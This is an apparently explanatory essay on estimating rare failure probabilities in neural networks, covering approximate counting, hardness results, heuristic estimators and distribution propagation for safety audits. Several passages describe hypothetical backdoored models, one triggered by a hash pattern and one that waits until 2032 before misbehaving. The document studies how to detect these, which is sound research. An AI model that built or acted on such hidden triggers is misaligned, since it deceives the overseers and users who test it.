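*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) nevertheless applies the method to small neural networks. It translates a network and a property into a formula and runs an approximate counter on it. The counter has to count only distinct settings of the original inputs, because a translation that only preserves whether a failing input exists may introduce extra variables that make one failing input correspond to many solutions.

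*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that handles both parity constraints and neurons directly. It was tested on binarized networks, in which each neuron outputs a single bit, by counting the small changes to an input that would alter the network's classification. The counter is designed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80 percent confidence, and it produces a certificate that a separate program can check. It gave certified answers for 86 percent of the counting problems within a limit of 5,000 seconds each, compared with 4 percent for the best existing method. This is strong progress, but it required a purpose-built solver and networks far simpler than a language model.

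Another option is to replace parity constraints with restrictions that ordinary verifiers can handle. CountingProVe, from Marzari and colleagues, finds some failing inputs, splits the input space at their median along one coordinate, and keeps one side at random. After s splits, it counts the failing inputs in the remaining piece exactly and multiplies by 2^s. This estimate is right on average, but because failing inputs cluster, one side of a split may contain many more of them than the other. Dividing the estimate by 2^β gives a probabilistic lower bound, which exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^-β, while parity constraints give both upper and lower bounds.

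### Families in which finding a solution is easy

The worst-case equivalence applies to search methods that can solve any problem in NP. For some restricted families of problems, finding a solution is easy, but counting the solutions may still be hard.

| Solutions to count | Finding one | Counting exactly | Estimating with small relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignments, three variables per clause | NP-hard | #P-complete | NP-hard |
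| Satisfying assignments of DNF formulas | Easy | #P-complete | Efficient |
| Perfect matchings in bipartite graphs | Easy | #P-complete | Efficient |
| Independent sets, at most 5 neighbors per vertex | Trivial | #P-hard | Efficient |
| Independent sets, at most 6 or more neighbors per vertex | Trivial | #P-hard | No efficient method unless NP = RP |

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of alternatives, such as (x1 and not x4) or (x2 and x3 and x5). Satisfying any one alternative satisfies the formula. Counting the satisfying assignments exactly is still #P-complete, because negating a formula made of three-variable clauses produces a DNF formula, and the two counts add up to 2^n for n variables.

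*Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter* (Soos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) credits Richard Karp and Michael Luby with the first efficient approximation. An alternative that fixes k variables is true on exactly 2^(n−k) assignments. The sum of these numbers, T, counts some assignments more than once. To correct for this, Karp and Luby pick an alternative with probability proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy it, fill in the other variables at random, and check whether the chosen alternative is the first on the list that the assignment satisfies. The true count is T times the fraction of draws that pass this check. With m alternatives, this fraction is at least 1/m, so the number of draws needed does not depend on p. For example, with 100 variables and two alternatives that each fix 40 of them, p is below 2 × 10^-12, but 1,000 draws estimate it to within about 3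 percent.

This is an ideal case for importance sampling because every draw is a satisfying assignment. But it does not help with the original three-variable clauses. If the DNF formula is true on all but one assignment in a trillion, even a tiny relative error in its count makes the remainder impossible to estimate.

Search and approximate counting are also both feasible for perfect matchings. In a bipartite graph of workers and jobs, a perfect matching gives every worker a different suitable job. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda sampled matchings with a random walk, then used the equivalence between sampling and counting to approximate their number. Chen and Liu (2026), in *An FPRAS for Counting Common Bases of Two Matroids*, extended this result to a much larger family of problems, resolving a longstanding open question with heavy use of the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and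 GPT-6 Astra Ultra. Matroids are structures that generalize linear independence, and their bases are the largest independent sets. Loosening the requirement that a set be a basis of both matroids makes a random walk fast, but valid solutions can then become exponentially rare. Chen and Liu compute weights that make valid solutions common again without changing their relative probabilities. The running time grows roughly as n^13, or about 10^26 steps for 100 elements, although they did not try to optimize it.

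Estimation can be harder than search, as independent sets show. An independent set is a group of vertices in a graph, no two of which are neighbors. Finding one is trivial because the empty set qualifies. But Sly (2010) proved in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* that if vertices can have six or more neighbors, no efficient algorithm can approximate the number of independent sets to any desired relative accuracy, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve without ever giving a false yes, and most theorists expect it to be smaller than NP. Dror Weitz had already found an efficient approximation method for graphs with at most five neighbors per vertex.

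The change between five and six comes from statistical physics. Suppose each independent set gets a weight of λ raised to the number of vertices it contains, so λ = 1 corresponds to ordinary counting. On an infinite tree in which every vertex has d neighbors, distant vertices can begin to influence each other once λ exceeds

(d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d.

This threshold is about 1.05 for d = 5 and 0.76 for d = 6. Above it, most independent sets in certain two-sided random graphs lean heavily toward one side. Sly links many such graphs together so that the leanings of most independent sets encode the best solution to the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. An accurate count of the independent sets would reveal how many edges that solution has between the groups. The empty set is an independent set that is easy to find, but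 finding it gives no information about these typical sets.

The same thing can happen in a neural network. Hecher and Lanzinger (2025) point out in *From Alternation to FPRAS* that formulas with two variables per clause can express independent sets, with one clause for each edge. The corresponding network has a unit ReLU(xu + xv − 1) for each edge between vertices u and v, and its output is ReLU(1 − the sum of these units). Its failing binary inputs are exactly the independent sets. We know in advance that the all-zeros input fails, but no efficient method can estimate p within a fixed factor for all such networks unless NP = RP. Allowing a larger fixed factor does not help, because we could sharpen the estimate by copying the graph.

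This is consistent with Stockmeyer's method, which requires finding independent sets that also satisfy parity constraints. The empty set violates about half of those constraints, and finding a set that satisfies them all can be hard. Converting an estimator into a search method avoids this difficulty, because fixing a variable in a DNF formula leaves another DNF formula, and fixing whether a vertex belongs to an independent set leaves a smaller graph. In all these families, an efficient estimator therefore gives an efficient search method, so none of them is an example of estimation being easier than search. Such an example would require an estimator that works on the whole distribution but not on the restrictions the descent uses.

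### From one failing input to a frequency

Suppose a red team has found one failing prompt and wants to know p, the probability of the behavior. The prompt shows only that p is at least the probability of drawing that exact prompt. For 20 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, that bound is about 10^-94.

The team can improve this bound by working out what triggers the failure. Suppose it keeps the first three tokens, randomizes the other 17, and gets failures in 400 of 1,000 runs. The probability that a random prompt starts with those three tokens is 8 × 10^-15, so p is probably at least about 3 × 10^-15. If the team finds several such patterns, it can combine them with Karp and Luby's method, which avoids counting any prompt twice.

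However many patterns the team finds, they give only a lower bound on p. Most failures might have a completely different cause, and p could be a million times higher than the bound. Collecting more failing prompts does not solve this unless they are representative, and red-teamers tend to find the failures that are easiest to think of. To show that p is small, the team needs either a method that can rule out failures in the rest of the input space or an estimator that does not depend on finding failures.

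## When estimation is easier than search

Cryptographic hash functions show that estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when finding an input that produces it is hard. SHA-256 turns an input of almost any length into a string of 256 bits. A computer can calculate this string almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. If the target behavior is a particular output, such as 256 zeros, a good estimate of p is 2^-256, or about 10^-77. Importance sampling would almost certainly return zero, because it would need to find an input that produces the target output to give any other estimate.

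### Why 2^-256 is a good estimate

SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, using additions, rotations and simple logical operations on blocks of 32 bits. A network of ReLUs can do all of this. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b".

Inverting the function is hard even with most of its steps removed. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) found inputs that produce chosen outputs of a 20-step version, and each took about 191 hours on a ten-core computer. Other researchers have described attacks on up to 47 steps, but those on 24 or more would need at least 2^240 evaluations, too many to carry out.

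*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) estimates the output's probability by working out how the bits are distributed after each operation in the function. Suppose the input bits are independent fair coin flips. Rotating a random block, or adding an unrelated number to it, gives another random block. The majority of three independent fair bits is also a fair bit. If we treat the inputs to each operation as independent, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, and each output bit equals 1 with probability 1/2. Treating the 256 output bits as independent then gives the output a probability of (1/2)^256.

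This argument is not a proof, because later steps combine the same bits repeatedly, so the operations' inputs are not independent. But a large departure from 2^-256 would probably be a weakness in the hash, and cryptographers have searched for such weaknesses for more than two decades. We can also test the reasoning on events common enough to sample. About one input in a million should give a hash that starts with 20 zero bits, and this is what happens in practice.

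### Why the estimate does not lead to an input

An accurate estimator would normally let us find a failing input by fixing one input bit at a time and keeping the half of the inputs with the larger estimate. This method fails on a hash function like SHA-256, which appears to behave as if it assigned a random 256-bit output to each of the 2^300 possible 300-bit inputs.

On average, 2^300 × 2^-256 = 2^44 inputs (about 18 trillion) hit a given target. Each input hits or misses independently, so the standard deviation is about 2^22, or four million. The estimate p = 2^-256 is therefore typically accurate to about one part in four million.

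Fixing an input bit halves the number of remaining inputs and, on average, the number of hits. The estimate stays at 2^-256 because the same argument holds when some input bits are constant.

| Input bits fixed | Average number of hits left | Chance that no hits are left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 trillion | Practically zero |
| 34 | 1,024 | Practically zero |
| 40 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 44 | 1 | 37% |
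| 50 | 1/64 | 98.4% |
| 60 | 1/65,536 | 99.998% |

With 34 bits fixed, the estimate is still accurate to about 3 percent. With 44 bits fixed, as many inputs remain as there are possible outputs. In this case, Christiano and colleagues put the chance that at least one input hashes to all zeros at 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. After a few more bits, the true probability is almost always zero, but the estimate is still 2^-256. Both halves get the same estimate at every step, so the procedure amounts to picking an input at random, and it ends at a failing input with probability 2^-256.

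This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which rule out an efficient estimator with bounded relative error on every network. A hash with 60 of its input bits fixed is also a network, and its true p is almost certainly zero, so an estimate of 2^-256 violates the error bound. An estimator that stayed accurate throughout the descent would find an input after 600 estimates, which would break SHA-256. If SHA-256 is secure, every efficient estimator must therefore be inaccurate at some step of the descent. It can still be accurate on the original distribution D, which is all a safety audit needs.

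The same reasoning applies to a network that misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with 100 zeros. Testers would need about 10^30 attempts to trigger the behavior, but an estimator that identified the hash function in the network's weights could output a probability of 2^-100 without any attempts. Hilton suggests defining D as a distribution over inputs whose hashes start with a long string of zeros. Nobody could draw a sample from D, but an estimator that works from the network's structure might still use it. The estimator could then show that the network misbehaves on all of D, rather than on a negligible fraction of ordinary inputs.

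### Three independent conditions

Knowing a network's structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that fires only when three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability 10^-6, and the structure of the network, the detector and D shows that they are independent, so the detector fires with probability 10^-18. Plain sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one failure, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

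Three million runs, a million per condition, give only a rough estimate. Each condition holds once on average, and there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one never holds, which makes the estimate zero. A hundred million runs, still ten billion times fewer than 10^18, would produce about a hundred examples of each condition if all three were checked every time. The product would then typically be within about 17 percent of the true value.

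The samples cannot establish that the conditions are independent. If the three never occur together in a hundred million runs, we can be 95 percent confident only that p is below 3 × 10^-8, which is thirty billion times the estimate. The rest of the argument depends on understanding the structure correctly. The Alignment Research Center gives a small example of how this can go wrong. In the formula (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3), each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both halves need x2 to be true.

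Whether search is difficult in the three-condition example depends on how the conditions use the input. If each condition depends on a different part of the prompt, the runs that measure how often each condition holds also provide a prompt that meets it, and a tester can splice the relevant parts together. But if each condition applies a different hash function to the whole prompt and checks whether the result starts with 20 zero bits, the best known way to find a failing prompt is to try about 10^18 prompts, even though the probability that all three conditions hold is easy to estimate at about 2^-60, again roughly 10^-18.

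Hilton describes a similar structure in a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave. Three neurons each detect a different detail of a news article, such as the president's name, and the model misbehaves when all three fire. An estimator could identify this combination as dangerous from the weights, without finding text that makes any of the neurons fire. But to estimate how often all three fire together, it would need estimates of how often each one fires and how their firing is related.

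### Right on average, wrong about almost every formula

Random formulas are a harder test of this kind of reasoning. A clause with three variables is false on one eighth of all assignments. If we treat the clauses as independent, a formula with m clauses is true on a fraction (7/8)^m of assignments. For the formula with three clauses and five variables, this gives 0.67, or about 21.4 of the 32 assignments. The true number is 20, slightly below the estimate, because no two of its clauses can be false together.

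The average fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula is exactly (7/8)^m. Suppose we draw m clauses independently, choosing three different variables for each clause and negating each variable with probability one half. Any fixed assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^m. Because this probability is the same for every assignment, it equals the average fraction.

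With 1,000 variables and 4.5 clauses per variable, m is 4,500 and the average p is about 10^-261. There are about 10^301 assignments, so the average number of solutions is about 10^40, even though almost every such formula has no solutions.

The reason is that random formulas go abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one as the number of clauses per variable increases. The cavity method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, predicts that this happens at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that at 4.268 the probability of a solution tends to zero as the number of variables grows. Language models did much of the mathematical work, and the proof checker Lean verified the result. The best lower bound that Vorobyev cites is 3.52. Zakharov (2026), in *Threshold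 existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability*, describes two recent proofs, one by Carenini and one by OpenAI, that the transition settles at a fixed ratio as formulas grow, though neither identifies that ratio.

Calculating the average number of solutions gives a much weaker upper bound of about 5.191, the ratio at which the average falls below one. Between 4.268 and 5.191, the average number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables, even though a typical instance has none.

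Vorobyev's theorem describes the limit as formulas become very large and gives no useful bound for 1,000 variables, but experiments on formulas with a few hundred variables already show a steep drop near the predicted ratio. Exact counting is of little help at this size. In October 2026, OpenAI published a counting algorithm that, if its proof is correct, refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve such formulas must grow exponentially. But Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in the proof of its running time. For random formulas near the transition, the proof guarantees no improvement over trying every assignment unless the number of variables, written in binary, has more than 500 billion digits.

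The average is so high because a tiny minority of formulas have an enormous number of solutions. If only one formula in 10^20 had any, for example, those formulas would need to average 10^60 solutions each for the overall average to be 10^40. Solutions come in large groups because similar assignments tend to satisfy the same clauses. If a given assignment satisfies a random formula of this size, flipping one variable produces another solution about one time in seven. On average, about 10^15 other solutions differ from the first in exactly ten variables.

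Changing one input bit of a random function gives an unrelated output, so its hits do not cluster like this. This difference explains why almost every random function from 300 bits to 256 bits has very close to the average number of hits, but random formulas with 4,500 clauses almost never have close to the average number of solutions.

### Choosing a reference class

Both estimates treat the object as a random draw from a population, called a reference class. The hash's reference class is all functions from 300 bits to 256 bits, and the formula's is all formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses. An estimate that is right on average over a reference class helps judge one member only if most members are close to the average, or if errors in one direction are acceptable.

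The Alignment Research Center's proposed standard requires an estimator to be accurate only on average. The network takes a second input, called the context, and the standard averages the estimator's squared error over random contexts. Requiring accuracy in every context would be too demanding. The context could be an arbitrary program, so the estimator would have to predict the worst possible program's behavior with no information about its structure. Another version of the standard also averages over the random choices made during training, and so over all the networks that the same training process could have produced.

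An estimate that is right on average offers some protection against underestimating a danger. At most one case in a thousand can have a probability at least 1,000 times the average, since otherwise the average would be higher. So at most one in a thousand random formulas with 4,500 clauses is true on more than about 10^-258 of assignments. There is no similar limit on overestimates. For these formulas, nearly every estimate is too high because the true probability is usually zero.

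This protection applies only if the network is a random draw from the reference class. Training selects weights for their effects, and an attacker may select them for a particular harmful effect. If we choose the wrong reference class, the estimate can be wrong by an enormous factor in either direction. The margin of error can still be small, because we calculate it by assuming that the class is correct.

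For example, suppose someone picks a secret assignment, draws random clauses, and keeps the first 4,500 that the assignment satisfies. Every formula made this way has a solution. Anyone who mistakes one for an ordinary random formula will wrongly conclude that it almost certainly has no solution. However, a variable that is true in the secret assignment is unnegated in about four sevenths of its appearances, rather than half. An estimator could detect this pattern by counting negations over the whole formula, and then switch to a better reference class.

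A hash can much more effectively hide how a network was built. Consider a network that takes 200-bit inputs and misbehaves when the input's hash equals a fixed 256-bit target. If the target is random, the expected number of failing inputs is 2^-56, and the average p is 2^-256. But if the builder chose the target by hashing a secret input, at least one failing input exists and p is at least 2^-200, about 7 × 10^16 times the 2^-256 estimate. In both cases, the target looks like random bits. Nobody knows a practical way to tell from the network alone how the builder chose the target, but someone who knew could correct the estimate immediately.

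## The presumption of independence as an estimation method

The estimates for hash functions and random formulas both multiply the probabilities of several events as if they were independent. Christiano and colleagues call this step the presumption of independence. If we know roughly how likely A and B are but not how they are related, our best guess for the probability of both is Pr[A] × Pr[B]. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the corresponding guess is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. If we later find a connection, we revise the guess. Mathematicians and physicists often reason this way. It is an open problem whether an algorithm could do so for any formally defined quantity, including a network's probability of failure.

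### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. It was unproven when Christiano and colleagues used it as their main example. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/ln² N, and there would be about N/ln² N pairs up to N. For N = 1 billion, that is about 2.3 million pairs. The estimate grows without limit as N grows, so if we also treat different pairs as independent, the conjecture is almost certainly true.

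The two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 only half of the time, compared with two thirds for a random number, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and those for larger primes are closer to 1. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32 percent, to 3.1 million. The true number is 3,424,506. Most of the remaining gap comes from using the density of primes near one billion for all smaller numbers. Using the density at each number instead gives 3,425,308, which is off by 0.02 percent.

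The same method fails for pairs of consecutive numbers. It predicts with probability 1 that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x, until we notice that one of the two numbers must be even. Its probabilities therefore account for chance, but not for the possibility that we have overlooked a dependence.

Some connections are much harder to notice. Similar reasoning predicts that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among values up to a million. There are none in that range, which has a probability of 5 percent under the estimate. This is because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a particular algebraic formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Accounting for this connection changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

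A Sudoku example from *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) shows how much an estimate can depend on where we presume independence. In a valid grid, each of the 27 rows, columns and three-by-three boxes contains every digit once. Treating these 27 constraints as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Filling every box correctly first, and then treating the 18 row and column constraints as independent, gives 15,218. The true number is about 6.67 × 10^21. Much of the error arises because once three side-by-side boxes and two of the rows running through them are correct, the third row must be correct too. If we count those rows together, do the same for columns, and presume independence only between rows and columns, the estimate is 6.66 × 10^21.

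Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the list. They warn that without formal rules for such arguments, nobody can measure how often equally convincing arguments would support false conclusions.

### Proof verifiers and heuristic estimators

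A proof verifier is an efficient program that takes a statement and a purported proof, and outputs whether the proof shows the statement is true, shows it is false, or leaves the matter unsettled. A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments Π, and always returns a number, G(X, Π). With no arguments, it returns a default guess. One valid proof settles a question, but new considerations can always overturn a heuristic argument, so the estimator takes a set of arguments and combines them into one best guess.

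*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. It also gives a simple example of heuristic estimation. Let X be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is the exact value, 78.

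This definition includes random sampling, but Christiano and colleagues want estimators that work deductively, from the definition of X to its consequences. Wu illustrates the difference with a circuit that has n input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose an estimator initially estimates the average output as 1/2, then is given 100 particular inputs on which the circuit outputs 1. Sampling would suggest that the circuit nearly always outputs 1. A deductive estimator would change its estimate only for those 100 of the 2^n inputs, because it has been given nothing that connects them to the others.

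Sampling usually gives more convincing estimates than deduction for common behaviors, but a deductive estimator can require far less computation when the behavior is rare, such as a particular hash output.

### Six desired properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good heuristic estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement | Formal? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant expectations | G(c, Π) = c for any constant c | Yes |
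| Linearity of expectation | G(aX + bY, Π) = a G(X, Π) + b G(Y, Π) | Yes |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that makes G(X, Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains it | Yes, once we choose a proof system |
| Independence of irrelevant arguments | Adding an argument that is irrelevant to X leaves G(X, Π) unchanged | No |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | G(X, Π) depends only on which arguments Π contains, not on their order or how often they appear | Yes |
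| Presumption of independence | G(XY, Π) = G(X, Π) × G(Y, Π) if Π gives no reason to think X and Y are related | No |

The two informal properties leave "irrelevant" and "a reason to think X and Y are related" undefined. Most of the difficulty is in defining the second, because an estimator has to detect such reasons to determine when to multiply.

Even the formal properties rule out some natural estimators. Consider an estimator that accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds on X and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that we can prove nothing else about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1, so the estimator violates linearity.

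Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and did not think these properties would guarantee reasonable estimates. They also wanted an estimator to resist spurious arguments. For example, once it has been given the argument about twin primes, no collection of misleading arguments should move its estimate far from the accepted value. Simple rules fail this test. One such rule lets an argument prove any property of the primes, then treats the primes as a random set with that property. Under this rule, a suitable choice of property can support any conclusion.

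### Valid arguments can make an estimate worse

The list does not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because no estimator could guarantee that. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof doubles the error. Similarly, the proof about √101 moves the estimate for the square roots from 90 to 90.5, further from the true sum of 78.

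An adversary can mislead the estimator by revealing only the terms that push the estimate in the wrong direction. Letting two sides argue does not solve this problem. For example, a sum of 100 terms equal to 2 and 200 terms equal to −1 has a total of 0. If the estimator guesses 0 for each unrevealed term and each argument reveals one term, then 50 arguments from each side raise the estimate to 100 − 50 = 50, because the side arguing for a high total has larger terms to reveal. The estimate returns to 0 once every term is known, but Christiano and colleagues construct infinite sums for which such a debate drives the estimate to infinity even though the true sum is finite.

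To interpret an estimate, we therefore need to know how the arguments were selected, and the estimator's inputs don't include that information. Christiano and colleagues still consider the estimate a reasonable belief when the arguments haven't been cherry-picked.

### A circuit with a shared input

Boolean circuits are a simple test case. A circuit applies a fixed sequence of logical operations, called gates, to input bits, and the task is to estimate the probability that it outputs 1 on random inputs. The simplest algorithm goes through the gates in order and treats each gate's two inputs as independent. If those inputs equal 1 with probabilities a and b, the estimated probability that the gate outputs 1 is ab for AND, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) for OR, and a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) for XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ.

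Christiano and colleagues run this algorithm on a small circuit with three inputs. The circuit below reproduces the structure and numbers of their example.

| Gate | Operation | Estimated probability of 1 | True probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | z1 OR z2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| g2 | z1 XOR z3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g3 | z2 OR z3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| g4 | g1 AND g2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| g5 | g2 AND g3 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
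| Output | g4 XOR g5 | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The first five estimates are exact, and the whole error arises at the last gate. Both g4 and g5 take g2 as an input, so they tend to be 1 together. Both are 1 whenever z1 and z3 differ and z2 is 1, which happens 25 percent of the time. If they were independent, both would be 1 with probability 9/64, or about 14 percent. They therefore differ less often than the algorithm estimates.

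An argument that accounts for the shared input improves the estimate. If g2 is 0, the output is 0. If g2 is 1, the output is g1 XOR g3, and treating those two gates as independent gives 3/8. Since g2 is 1 half of the time, the new estimate is 3/16, or 0.19. This is too low, but much closer to the true value of 0.25 than the original 0.47. A second argument corrects the remaining error. When z1 and z3 differ, exactly one of them is 1, so g1 and g3 differ exactly when z2 is 0. That happens half of the time, so 1/2 replaces 3/8 and the estimate becomes 1/4.

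### Three estimates for a formula

The Alignment Research Center makes similar refinements for formulas with three variables per clause. They start from the estimate of 0.670 that treating the clauses as independent gave for the formula

(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5),

whose true value is 0.625.

A first refinement considers how many variables are true. If most variables in a formula appear without "not", an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy many clauses at once, and treating the clauses as independent gives too low an estimate. We can instead fix the number k of true variables, multiply the clauses' probabilities for that k, and average the results over k, weighting each k by its probability. With n variables, the first clause is false only if x3 is true and x1 and x4 are false, so it holds with probability

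1 − C(n − 3, k − 1)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of n.

For the three-clause formula, this again gives 0.670, because the variable appearances are almost balanced, with five plain and four negated. If we delete every "not", 23 of the 32 assignments satisfy the formula, a fraction of 0.719. Treating clauses as independent still gives 0.670, while conditioning on the number of true variables overcorrects to 0.762.

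Individual variables can also be unbalanced. Suppose one variable appears plain in 20 clauses and never negated. Setting it to true satisfies all 20 at once, and taking this into account makes the estimate about seven times higher. In general, if variable i appears plain in a clauses and negated in b of the m clauses, the estimate that takes only this variable's negations into account is

e_i = ½ × [(3/4)^a + (3/4)^b] × (7/8)^(m − a − b).

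This is the average value of p over all formulas with the same negations for variable i and random negations for the other variables.

The Center combines these single-variable estimates by linear regression, choosing the combination with the smallest mean squared error over formulas with random negations. In that reference class, each e_i depends on a different set of coin flips, so the best linear combination adds up their separate corrections:

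estimate = (7/8)^m + the sum over all variables of [e_i − (7/8)^m].

In the three-clause formula, x1 appears only once, so it doesn't change the estimate. Each of the other four variables appears once plain and once negated, so neither of its values helps satisfy both clauses, and each variable lowers the estimate by 0.0137. The result is 0.615, much closer to the true value of 0.625 than either earlier estimate. If every "not" is deleted, the same method gives 0.725, and the true value is 0.719.

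Regression can also produce impossible answers. In a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, where each variable appears six times plain and six times negated, each variable lowers the estimate by about 12 percent of its starting value, (7/8)^40. The ten corrections together exceed that value, so the estimated probability is about −0.0008. We could replace negative estimates with zero, but this would break linearity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a thesis on forming reasonable beliefs with limited computation and information, develops the regression approach and considers which further properties to require of an estimator.

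### Moving a distribution through a network

The same approach works on neural networks. An estimator starts with a description of the whole input distribution and updates it layer by layer, without running individual inputs. The methods differ in how much of the description they keep.

Mean propagation keeps only the average value of each unit. This is exact for sums. For a product, it multiplies the two averages, which can be badly wrong. For example, if z is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, then z² has mean 1, but mean propagation gives 0 × 0 = 0.

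Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair, and models the units in a layer as jointly Gaussian. The linear part of a layer multiplies the values by a weight matrix A and adds constants b, so it turns a mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ into exactly Aμ + b and AΣAᵀ. The ReLUs require an approximation, because their outputs are no longer Gaussian.

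We can do one such step by hand. Take two independent standard normal inputs and two units with the totals

t1 = 0.6x1 + 0.8x2 + 1

t2 = 0.8x1 − 0.6x2 + 1.

Each total has mean 1 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Wu gives the formulas for a ReLU whose total has mean μ and standard deviation σ. With α = μ/σ, and with Φ and φ for the standard normal distribution function and density,

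mean of the output = μΦ(α) + σφ(α)

mean of the squared output = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α).

Here α is 1, Φ(1) is 0.8413 and φ(1) is 0.2420. The mean is 0.8413 + 0.2420 = 1.0833, and the mean square is 2 × 0.8413 + 0.2420 = 1.9246. The variance is therefore 1.9246 − 1.0833² = 0.7511. The ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, which raises the mean and lowers the variance.

Now let the network's output be the sum of the two ReLUs, with mean 2.167 and variance 1.502, and let the target behavior be an output above 10. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 10 with probability 8 × 10^-11, but the true probability is about 8 × 10^-9, roughly 90 times higher. The estimate is too low even though the mean and variance are exact, because the ReLUs reduce the variance by cutting off only the lower tails, whereas a Gaussian with the reduced variance has thinner tails on both sides. This kind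 of error has little effect on estimates of an average output but a large effect on estimates of a tail probability.

If the totals of two units are correlated, finding the covariance of their outputs requires a two-dimensional integral with no closed form. An estimator can compute the integral numerically, or apply the ReLUs one at a time and fit a new Gaussian after each. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a simpler approximation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For ReLUs, it multiplies the covariance of the totals by the two units' probabilities of being active, Φ(αi) and Φ(αj). In the example, a covariance of 0.5 would become 0.5 × 0.8413² ≈ 0.35.

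### Tracking higher-order interactions

Cumulant propagation adds more detail by tracking cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z]), and measures an interaction that the pairwise covariances do not capture. If all three are the same variable, it measures how lopsided the distribution is. It is zero for a Gaussian and about 0.38 for each ReLU output in the example, because the output's distribution has a longer upper tail.

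Higher-order cumulants isolate interactions among larger groups of variables. If some variables in a group are independent of the rest, the group's joint cumulant is zero. Cumulant propagation therefore sets untracked cumulants to zero, which extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups. The number of cumulants of order k grows roughly as the number of units to the power k, so tracking all of them soon takes a lot of computation. An argument can then be a list of the cumulants worth tracking.

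Cumulant propagation has every property on the list of six except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and that we do not track the covariance of X with Z. Setting it to zero gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

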